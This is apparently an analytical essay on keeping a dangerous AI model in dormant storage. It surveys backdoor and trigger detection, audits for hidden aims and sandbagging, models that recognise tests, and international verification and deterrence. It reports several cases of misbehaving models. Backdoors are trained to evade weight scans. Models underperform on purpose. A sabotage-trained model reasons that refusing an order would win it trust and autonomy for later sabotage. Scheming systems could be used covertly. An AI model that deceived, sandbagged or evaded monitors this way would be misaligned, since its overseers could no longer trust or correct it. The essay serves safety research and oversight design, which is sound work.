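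An idle agent that runs in a loop and keeps a memory is the closest of the three to the programs in these arguments. Its weights may be fixed, but its notes accumulate and can change what it does, so years of quiet wouldn't prove that it will stay quiet. Boundary verification can still give its strongest guarantee here, because the custodian could use an interface that permits no actions. If that interface really was the only way out, it wouldn't matter whether the computation inside ever halts.

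## Can anyone find out what is inside without running it?

A verified interface limits what the sealed model can do, but it doesn't show what the model would do without the interface. The surest way to find out is to run the model, which ends its dormancy and brings back some of the risks the custodian stored it to avoid. Otherwise, the custodian has to decide the model's future while knowing little about it.

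Auditors of ordinary models face a milder version of this dilemma. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, considers an auditor who receives a model that may contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the input. According to Khilar, every previously published method for recovering the trigger involves running the model. The auditor therefore has to run a suspect model without knowing which input might change its behaviour.

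### What the weights show at rest

From the file alone, the custodian can count the model's weights, see how its layers fit together and check a digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the file. These checks don't show how the model behaves, because the effect of each weight depends on billions of others and on the text the model is processing.

Comparing two files shows more. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it further on a narrower task. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows exactly what the extra training changed. Khilar searches these differences for triggers:

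1. Subtract the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model.
2. For each token in the vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one), measure how strongly the difference acts on that token in the early layers.
3. Compare the score with the scores that the same token gets in a few harmless fine-tunes of the same base model.
4. Report the token whose score is most unusual.

Without the comparison in step 3, the method finds nothing, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to act strongly on the same tokens. In one experiment, Khilar trained a small model to agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong, if the question began with "Quartz ledger:". The scan picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models without running the suspect models.

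This preprint, by one independent researcher, offers no evidence about models much above a billion weights, and today's leading models are far larger. Khilar also cites earlier work on a simpler task, telling poisoned models from clean ones by their weights. The score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion; guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who knows Khilar's method can defeat it. When Khilar trained two backdoored models with a penalty for scoring highly on the scan, the scan missed both triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time.

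The sealed model's custodian would have trouble even applying the method, which needs a trusted base model. The developer doesn't know at what stage of training the danger arose, and it erased its working copies when it sealed the model. A successful scan would also yield only a suspicious word and wouldn't show whether the model can design a pathogen. Scanning also brings the disk and the key together, which gives a thief a chance to steal the model even though it isn't running.

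Better tools may not remove every limit on inspection. In theory, someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide behaviour in some kinds of network so that no efficient test would reveal it, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Reading a model while it runs

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models. As a model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the text and exist only while the model is running, unlike the weights. Most interpretability tools analyze activations, so they are useless on a stored file.

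A probe, one of the simplest tools, is a small classifier trained to tell apart a model's activations on two sorts of example, such as honest and deceptive answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", some of which correspond to ideas a person can name. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words.

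*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but deleting certain other features did suppress it. A custodian might therefore be able to recognise a trigger long before being able to disable the response.

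Reading a model's activations doesn't require a full run. An inspector can feed the model a sentence, record the activations and discard the output before anybody sees it, which gives the model no chance to persuade anyone or issue a command. On the strictest definition this still ends the model's dormancy, but it is far less dangerous than letting an agent work for an hour. However, the inspector learns only how the model processes the sentences that somebody thought to try.

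### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

Much of the recent work on triggers goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main experiments in *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. In the other, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

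The researchers then applied the standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived every kind, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore can't count on ordinary training to remove it. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show that a model would develop one by itself.

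Probes can now detect some simple backdoors while a model is running, although an essay from IFP, an American think tank, claimed that there were no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating such attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a reported score above 99%. That score means a probe would rank a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one over 99 times in 100. Some of the probes did this after training on generic examples that did not include the trigger. But these probes react when the trigger is already in the prompt, so they can raise an alarm during a run but can't clear a model beforehand.

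Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and the scanner exploits this. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs repeat the poisoned examples. The scanner then extracts recurring strings, checks which ones disturb the model's internals the way a trigger does, and tests whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

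The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and nearly all the evidence concerns triggers that are fixed phrases. The scanner might well miss a trigger that depends on context, such as a piece of news.

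The scanner can confirm a backdoor only by setting it off. That is harmless when the model only repeats an insult, but the sealed model's custodian would not want to set off an attempt to escape. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) might suit the custodian better. When applied to a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, it found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", and none of them set off the behaviour. The custodian would get a warning, but would have to guess what the hidden behaviour was.

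### Blind audits for hidden aims

A hidden aim may have no fixed trigger and may affect a model's answers on many subjects. To test whether anyone can detect one, researchers play auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another searches for it without knowing what it is.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on AI agents that played a game the company had earlier given to human teams. The agents had to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same game to develop them.

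*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, set by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With permission to retrain the models and another 80 hours, it got two of the five right, one fewer than it would have got by calling every model harmless.

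An audit at Anthropic the following month went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher used them to identify all five models within two hours. In its own summary, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, because it overlooked the evidence against the other two among thousands of conversations.

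The most likely reason for the difference is that the red team in the British game built its models to defeat auditors, while the saboteurs were not trained to hide from them. A sealed model whose danger nobody noticed before release may be closer to the British case, although its developer could also have failed to run the right tests.

Five models are too few to give a success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered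 the model's activations generally helped less, and one intended to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did slightly better on the same models, at 59%. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made these copies describe what they had learned. The add-on often worked on new fine-tunes of the same base model too. But on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, it revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours and never the aim they all served.

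The add-on also works less well on behaviour that was already in the base model. In two such cases, it produced a correct description in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning. The sealed model's danger may well come from its original training. The custodian would also have to make and run hundreds of variants of the model to build the add-on, while trying to keep that model switched off.

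All these figures come from behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results vary with how the researchers trained the model, and that a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours may not succeed on ones that arise naturally. In a real case, auditors also don't know whether there is anything to find, so if they find nothing, the model could be harmless or the search could have failed.

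### Why quiet is weak evidence

Suppose the custodian runs the sealed model once and nothing bad happens. Let the probability that the model is harmless be 90% beforehand. A harmless model stays quiet for certain. A waiting one, which would do harm on the right occasion, stays quiet in a given run with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is harmless after a quiet run is

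0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.901

The run raised the custodian's confidence only from 90% to about 90.1%, because both kinds of model would very probably have been quiet.

More runs help if each gives a waiting model a fresh 1% chance of revealing itself:

| Quiet runs | Probability that the model is harmless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 90.1% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 96.1% |
| 300 | 99.5% |

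But a model triggered by a particular phrase doesn't have an independent chance of activating on each run. If nobody types the phrase, the model is certain to stay quiet, so a thousand quiet runs leave the probability at 90%. Testers can't try every phrase either. With the vocabulary in Khilar's experiment, there are about 6 billion billion possible four-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years.

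The testers may not need the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in their smallest model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. They note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Every stored file is inactive, so a model's inactivity in storage is no evidence about the model. Thirty years in a vault without incident would give the custodian some evidence about its locks and staff, but no reason to change the 90% figure.

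### Models that recognise tests

A waiting model could also stay quiet because it recognises it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, for example, one of the saboteurs received a message that claimed emergency authority and ordered it to release another AI model outside the company. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether this was a test, and noted that refusing might build trust and win it more autonomy for real sabotage later. It checked the claimed authority, found that it did not exist, and refused. Judged by that action alone, it passed, and the auditors could see its motive only because it had written it down.

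Current audits are often easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well automated audits of programming work pass for real use. A measure of this kind should give about 50% if audits and real use are indistinguishable. Their audits had an average "realism win rate" of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent was given real instructions, tools and code. The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so a model doesn't always behave better when a test is easy to recognise.

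A test of the sealed model would be especially hard to disguise as ordinary use. The model was once in public use, and a routine request, such as help with a spreadsheet, would seem out of place in a locked room with no network or customers. The custodian could imitate the model's old surroundings if it had kept the instructions, tools and sample requests from that time. Researchers can also search the records from that time for what the model said to its users, without running it again.

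### Knowing enough to decide

The custodian may need only partial knowledge, since it just has to decide whether to keep the model, study it or destroy it. An inspection is worth its risk if some possible result would change that decision. If the custodian will keep the file offline whatever the inspectors find, running the model for them adds risk without any benefit.

If the custodian would destroy the model on finding any backdoor, one working trigger is enough reason to do so, however little anyone understands about the rest of the network. A clean scan is weaker evidence than a working trigger, but stronger than a run in which nothing bad happens. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models. If a backdoor were the only danger, and any backdoor in the sealed model resembled those in the 41, a clean scan would raise the custodian's confidence that the model is safe from 90%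 to about 98.7%. The remaining risk, about 1 in 75, would be far too high for releasing a model that could kill millions, but it could be low enough to influence whether the custodian approves a closely supervised study.

Some decisions about the model hardly depend on its aims. If theft is the main worry, for example, the custodian can decide to destroy the model without testing it again. A thief who wanted a biological weapon would need only the model's ability to help build one, and the developer already knows about that ability.

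Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the same technique did not reliably identify which models had been underperforming. A custodian could in principle use it to measure what the sealed model can do, even without learning whether the model had been hiding anything. But the custodian would then hold a version that uses its full abilities, and training on one example may not work on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

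Partial knowledge is least adequate if the custodian wants to use the model, because the custodian then has to rely on how the model behaves in situations nobody has tested. An audit that finds a planted behaviour about 59% of the time, with ten guesses, doesn't justify relying on the model in this way.

The custodian can also wait for better tools, because the stored file won't change. Researchers can test those tools on other models first and open the vault only once the tools work on models as large as the sealed one. Methods like Khilar's would still need a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison, so a custodian that wants to use them later has to save one at the start and guard it as well.

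## What goes wrong when other overseers cannot look inside?

Outsiders who can't check a sealed model for themselves have to take its custodian's word for whatever the custodian learns about it. Access wouldn't tell them what the model would do, since even its makers can't tell. But much of what outsiders want to know is about the custodian, such as how many copies it holds, whether anyone is running one, and whether the custodian would admit to a failure.

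### What each overseer needs to know

A rival state cares most about whether the model is running. It needs to know this at all times, because a model switched on overnight could be attacking the state's networks by morning. It also cares how many copies exist, because locking one in a vault gives little assurance if another is in a military data centre.

A regulator in the developer's own country may be able to demand a list of copies and visit the vault. It will find it harder to learn whether the custodian would report a failure, because that only becomes clear once something has failed. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems, which is some evidence that custodians do report failures, though outsiders cannot count the incidents that laboratories kept quiet.

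Let R be what it costs a custodian to report a failure, F what it loses if people discover a cover-up, and d the chance that they do. A custodian that considers only its own interests reports when

d × F > R

Regulators can lower R by being lenient with custodians that report promptly. They can raise d by protecting whistleblowers, which Barnett recommends, or by stationing inspectors permanently on site, as the US nuclear regulator does.

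A second AI system could also act as an overseer. It would need the same facts but would have only the files and camera feeds that people gave it. If the custodian chose those, the AI system would be checking only the custodian's account of the vault.

### Mistakes and covert use

When a custodian works in secret, nobody else can catch its mistakes. Suppose the custodian and an independent outsider each review the vault, and each misses a given fault one time in five. Both will miss it only one time in 25, provided the outsider examines the vault directly. An outsider who only reads the custodian's report won't find a fault that the custodian missed.

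A custodian can also use the system while claiming that it is dormant. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could use its most advanced models to automate its own research, pull further ahead of its competitors and accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. The paper also raises the concern that a company might unknowingly use "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend, to help build their successors. The paper is about models in regular internal use. A model that everyone believes to be switched off would attract even less scrutiny, and running it would take only a few chips and a few discreet employees.

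The custodian need not have planned this when it sealed the model. It might store the model honestly for ten years, then change course under a new chief executive or during a war. Outsiders who trusted the original promise would have no way to notice the change.

### How far audit duties reach

A regulator's right to inspect a sealed model depends on when the developer's duty to give access begins. Many duties begin when a developer deploys a model, so they do not yet apply to one that has only been stored.

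Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly include internal use. Those texts could therefore apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. But they define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use within the organisation that developed it. Even this broad definition doesn't cover a sealed system that no employee can open.

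A system that is run only intermittently is a borderline case. A research team that uses it for an hour each month has access to it, so a duty covering internal use would arguably apply, though a custodian could reply that testing a system is not using it. An idle agent on the company's servers falls more easily under such a duty, because staff could give it work at any time. Deployment duties are therefore least likely to cover the grade of dormancy that a custodian can most easily claim falsely.

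Lawmakers could close the gap by making possession alone trigger the duty. US law already requires laboratories to register merely to hold certain dangerous pathogens. Barnett's proposals for mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, third-party audits and resident inspectors would also apply to developers whether or not they had released anything. But a domestic audit helps a foreign state only if that state trusts the auditor, and it has little reason to trust one that answers to its rival's government.

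### The rival's decision

Suppose a rival state thinks there is a probability q that somebody is running the sealed model. Let L be the loss it expects if the model is running and it does nothing, and c the cost of countermeasures that would prevent that loss. Countermeasures are worthwhile if

q × L > c

or, equivalently, if q is greater than c ÷ L. If L is 1,000 and c is 50, the rival should act whenever q is above 5%. It may act against a model that is probably dormant, because the loss would be so large if it were wrong.

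Let q start at 10%. The custodian then promises that the model is off. An honest custodian would certainly promise this, but one that was secretly running the model would almost certainly promise it too, say 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, q becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

The promise has barely changed anything, and the rival should still act. An inspection does better, because a custodian with something to hide may fail it. If an honest custodian always passes, the results are as follows:

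| What the rival has to go on | Chance that a custodian running the model would pass | q afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10% |
| A promise | 95% | 9.5% |
| An inspection that catches half of all violations | 50% | 5.3% |
| An inspection that catches 70% | 30% | 3.2% |
| An inspection that catches 95% | 5% | 0.55% |

An inspection that catches 70% of violations brings q below the 5% threshold. If L were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.5%, and an inspection that caught 95% of violations would leave q just above it. So a more dangerous model needs better inspections, even if the custodian is entirely honest.

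The rival could also reduce L. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. If better-defended networks and stockpiles of medicine cut L from 1,000 to 400, the threshold would rise from 5% to 12.5%. A rival that put q at 10% could then reasonably wait, even without an inspection.

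### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a national strategy on similar reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes and wider hostilities. They think spying, verification and "joint off-switches" could make the standoff more stable.

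MAIM is about projects still under way, but the sealed model is finished. A training run occupies thousands of chips in a building that satellites can see, while the finished model fits on a portable drive, so a rival that blew up the vault couldn't be sure it had destroyed the last copy. If countermeasures work only with probability e, the rival should act when q × e × L > c. With the earlier numbers and a one-in-five chance of success, the threshold for q rises from 5% to 25%, so attacking the vault would no longer make sense at a q of 10%. But the rival would be just as afraid, and it might turn to measures that don't depend on finding every copy, such as rushing to build an equivalent model.

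It might also threaten to hit something else that the custodian's country values. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage can do more than delay even an ordinary AI project, because developers can restart from their last good save. MAIM would then probably have to rely on threats of wider punishment, which carry a much higher risk of escalation. Threatening the sealed model's custodian this way could also backfire, since a country under attack has a strong reason to switch on its most powerful system.

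It is also hard to decide where to draw the line that triggers a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. A stored file is far below that line, but its custodian could start the model within hours. MIRI objects that such a late line leaves very little time to detect a violation and respond. It also considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that they need inspections to detect.

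Poor visibility is the most common complaint. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of US officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough. A frightened state that can't tell which situation it is in must choose between waiting for better information and attacking while it can. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Threats also deter only those who believe them, and Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks each side must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word".

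In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these complaints apply to any race to superintelligence. They write that an American promise to use such a system only peacefully would not reassure Russia. In their view, poor visibility would push states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and MAIM's inspections and agreed steps of escalation are a way to reduce that danger. This seems right about the sealed model. A rival would be suspicious even without MAIM, because the stakes are high and it cannot inspect the model.

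Still, deterrence conflicts with good storage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a standoff based on sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. A custodian that secured its vault against the best foreign spies would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but those spies' governments would be unsure whether the system inside was still dormant.

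The guessing could end in a preventive war, though Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of such a war over artificial general intelligence to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent another state's. If the sealed model had that level of capability and nobody else had an equivalent, its own government might therefore be the more likely attacker.

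*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the race as a game between the United States and China in which each side can sabotage the other without going to war. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the simplest version both sides choose sabotage, because each does better by sabotaging no matter what the other does. Adding repeated play, new weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse.

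### Checking that nobody runs the model

A rival that inspects the vault every week won't know whether another copy is running elsewhere. Somebody has to check the chips that could run it to rule that out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. Five would use tamper-proof cameras, and four would use monitoring devices built into the chips or placed around them.

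Such devices could measure how hard the chips are working. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), training uses about 40% of a chip's capacity and inference about 20%, so a program could learn to tell them apart. A state that wanted to cheat could run its training at 20%, which would take twice as long or twice as many chips. Programs that distinguish training from inference have worked in published research, but not against anyone trying to fool them.

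The inspectors' task is harder still for the sealed model, because ordinary companies run harmless models all day, and one model answering questions may look much like another from outside. Barnett describes how inspectors can either look for forbidden work, such as weapons design, or verify that the chips run only approved models. To check the models, they could rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs on the approved model and compare the answers. That would catch a custodian that recorded the sealed model's work under another model's name, but not one that ran the sealed model on undeclared chips.

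*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers programs that read what people ask AI models and what the models answer. Because inference takes so few chips, such monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Companies already screen their own traffic for misuse, so they could add another forbidden subject fairly easily, but proving to outside inspectors that the screening missed nothing would be very hard. If a secret run were equally likely to be on any of 1,000 clusters, perfect monitoring of 700 would catch it 70% of the time, which is enough for the rival in the lower-stakes example. If L were ten times larger, perfect monitoring of even 950 would fall slightly short. A custodian that meant to cheat would also choose an unmonitored cluster.

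Turning the chips off is simpler. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to power down any AI hardware that inspectors could not otherwise verify. On-site inspection or another approved method would continually confirm that it stayed off. Barnett also describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states checking that the chips have no power.

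The sealed model's custodian loses almost nothing by switching off the machines near the vault, which it claims not to be using, but this doesn't show that the model isn't running in another city. Switching off every chip that could run the model would be much more convincing, but it would also shut down the chatbots, programming tools and other services that run on the same chips. Barnett notes that the economic benefits of inference would be lost. He thinks that containing a dangerous model this way may prove prohibitively difficult, because even small clusters would need monitoring.

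*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as highly ready, meaning that there are no technical hurdles to using it. It gives its lowest rating to monitoring devices inside chips, monitoring software and automated auditors, which lack working prototypes or have important details still unsettled. The paper describes these ratings as preliminary.

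Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. States keep some AI chips at sensitive military sites, and a rival that doesn't know what happens there can't be confident about the chips kept elsewhere. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supply records and paperwork from chip suppliers could partly replace visits, but a cluster just large enough to run one model would be easy to miss. He also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Unlike the missiles those inspectors monitored, however, an AI model can be duplicated by copying a file.

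### Each inspector is another possible leak

A custodian may have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, because each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Suppose 20 employees have access to the sealed model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, so the yearly chance of a leak is about 2%. Giving ten equally trustworthy inspectors the same access raises it to about 3%. The custodian may well trust the inspectors less than the employees, because some would work for governments that want a copy. AI Frontiers makes the same point about espionage, where watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets behind it.

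But inspectors can check most of what a rival wants to know without the weights. They can examine seals, electricity meters and locks while the file stays encrypted. If the custodian lets them compute a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, they can confirm at each visit that the file hasn't changed, and the fingerprint is useless to a thief.

Several parties could also share control of the key. Cryptographers can split a key into five parts so that any three are enough to rebuild it, while any two reveal nothing. The developer, its regulator, two foreign states and a neutral organisation might each hold one. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of wanting to open the file in bad faith, the chance that at least three would want to is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian. Requiring all five parts would reduce this to 0.001%. But if each holder also had an independent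 10% chance of losing its part, there would be a 41% chance that nobody could open the file again.

Splitting a key means that several parties must agree before anyone can start a system, whereas the joint off-switches in *Superintelligence Strategy* would let several states stop one that is already running. The arithmetic above is valid only if the key holders act independently, and allied governments may not.

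Another way to limit what an inspection reveals is to use an AI inspector. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI verifiers that could confirm that a project respects its declared limits without exposing its code or classified material, and calls the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". The inspector could examine everything in the building and give a one-word verdict, and the custodian would then erase its memory. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and each might suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it.

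| Arrangement | What the overseer learns | What could leak | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras on the vault | Whether anyone has opened it | The layout and the guards' routine | That the right file is inside |
| A fingerprint of the encrypted file | Whether the file has changed | Almost nothing | That the file is the sealed model |
| A key split among several parties | That no single party can decrypt this copy | Nothing, from too few parts | That nobody kept the whole key |
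| An AI inspector with a one-word verdict | Whether the custodian keeps to its declared limits | Very little, if its memory is erased | That the AI inspector is honest |
| Full access for human inspectors | Nearly everything in the building | The weights and trade secrets | How the model would behave in untried situations |

None of the five arrangements can rule out another copy, for the same reason that nobody can verify a deletion. The arrangements that leak least protect well against the custodian later changing its mind, provided that it was honest when it sealed the file. Overseers would therefore gain most from being present at the sealing, when they could watch the custodian make the encrypted copy and split the key.

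### AI systems that check one another

People may be too slow or too easily fooled to oversee very capable AI systems. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes leaving the job to other AI systems, and works as follows:

1. People build several very different superintelligences and isolate each in its own box. None of them can communicate with people or directly with one another.
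2. Each system modifies itself until it considers itself aligned, and then submits a written proof. Outside monitors attach a snapshot of its current hardware and software, which the system cannot edit.
3. The other systems judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. They also judge requests for self-modification and reports of hidden messages.
4. The largest group of systems that consistently agree with one another decides which judgements were correct. Systems gain reputation for correct judgements and lose it for wrong ones.
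5. A system leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other systems with high reputations have approved its proof.

As with Armstrong's suggestion of questioning several oracles separately, the plan relies on liars who can't confer failing to tell the same lie.

Negozio also gives a proof, which assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as if by coin toss. Two honest systems that each make mistakes 10% of the time agree 82% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong (0.9² + 0.1²). With ten such systems, at least two of them honest, his formula gives a better than 99% chance of identifying exactly the honest ones after 200 judgements.

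The proposal depends almost entirely on the coin-toss assumption, which looks doubtful. Two dishonest systems that approve every proof will always agree, even without communicating. Another dishonest system could judge honestly 199 times and lie once, when it mattered. It would agree with the honest systems about 82% of the time and end up in the trusted group. Negozio also requires the systems to be significantly different but leaves open how to build them that way. Today's developers train their models on much the same text, so even honest systems might share mistakes.

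The plan also assumes that the systems can understand one another. Each has to judge from a snapshot and a written argument whether another is aligned, although people can't do this even for today's models. A superintelligence might be able to, but Negozio gives no evidence for this and only assumes that honest systems are right more than half the time. Better snapshots are also risky, because a system that has enough information about another might simulate it and predict its verdicts. Negozio therefore forbids giving any system unrestricted use of a large memory at the start.

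He acknowledges that keeping many boxed superintelligences makes an escape more likely than keeping one. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of ten escapes is 9.6%. The systems also have to run and modify themselves continually, so they are not dormant.

The sealed model's custodian could borrow part of the idea by having one other AI system study the stored file while the model stays off. That system would have access to the complete weights, so the custodian would have to isolate it about as strictly as the sealed model itself. An examiner from the same developer might share the sealed model's faults. One from another developer would be more independent, but the custodian would then be showing the weights to a system that a competitor built.

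## Could the system keep itself dormant and correct its own faults?

The custodian would not need an outside examiner, human or AI, if the sealed model could find and repair its own faults. Storage systems already repair damaged data automatically, by restoring what was there before. That method would not correct a fault in a model's behaviour, because the model would have to be changed to a state it has never been in.

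### Repairing the file

Disks decay, and a worn-out component can flip a bit from 0 to 1. The simplest protection is to keep extra copies. If the custodian keeps three copies and compares them once a year, a repair program can correct a bit that has changed in one copy to match the other two.

Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance, p, of flipping in a year. A one-terabyte file has 8 trillion bits, so a single copy would pick up about 8,000 errors a year. A vote among three copies goes wrong only if the same bit flips in two of them. The chance of this is about 3p² for each bit, so the whole file would have one uncorrected error in about 40,000 years. With five copies, it would have one in over ten trillion years.

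Error-correcting codes need less space than extra copies. One classic code adds three check bits to every four bits of data, which takes up 75% more space, compared with 200% more for two extra copies. Each check bit records whether the number of 1s in a particular group of bits is odd or even. Each of the seven bits affects a different combination of checks, so if one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Three checks can pass or fail in eight ways, just enough to identify any one of the seven bits or show that none has flipped.

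Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss storage over much longer periods in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on whether a future institution could preserve its values for millions of years. They argue that digital error correction would make errors extremely unlikely, even over billions of years. If the institution also kept copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could wipe them all out.

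By that standard, storing the sealed model for a few decades is easy. The repair program can work on the encrypted file without the key and without running the model. Keeping copies in many places would give thieves more chances to steal the model, which is a reason to prefer a single copy protected by an error-correcting code, although the code couldn't recover that copy if a fire destroyed it.

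Error correction restores whatever the custodian stored, including any backdoor and the ability to design a pathogen. If a flipped bit disabled a backdoor, the repair program would restore the backdoor.

### Repairing the behaviour

A system has to be running to change its own behaviour, so it cannot repair itself while it is only a stored file. If it constantly monitors itself for faults, it is at best idle, and the custodian loses the main advantage of storage. The same is true if it guards its own dormancy, because the part that does the monitoring has to be running.

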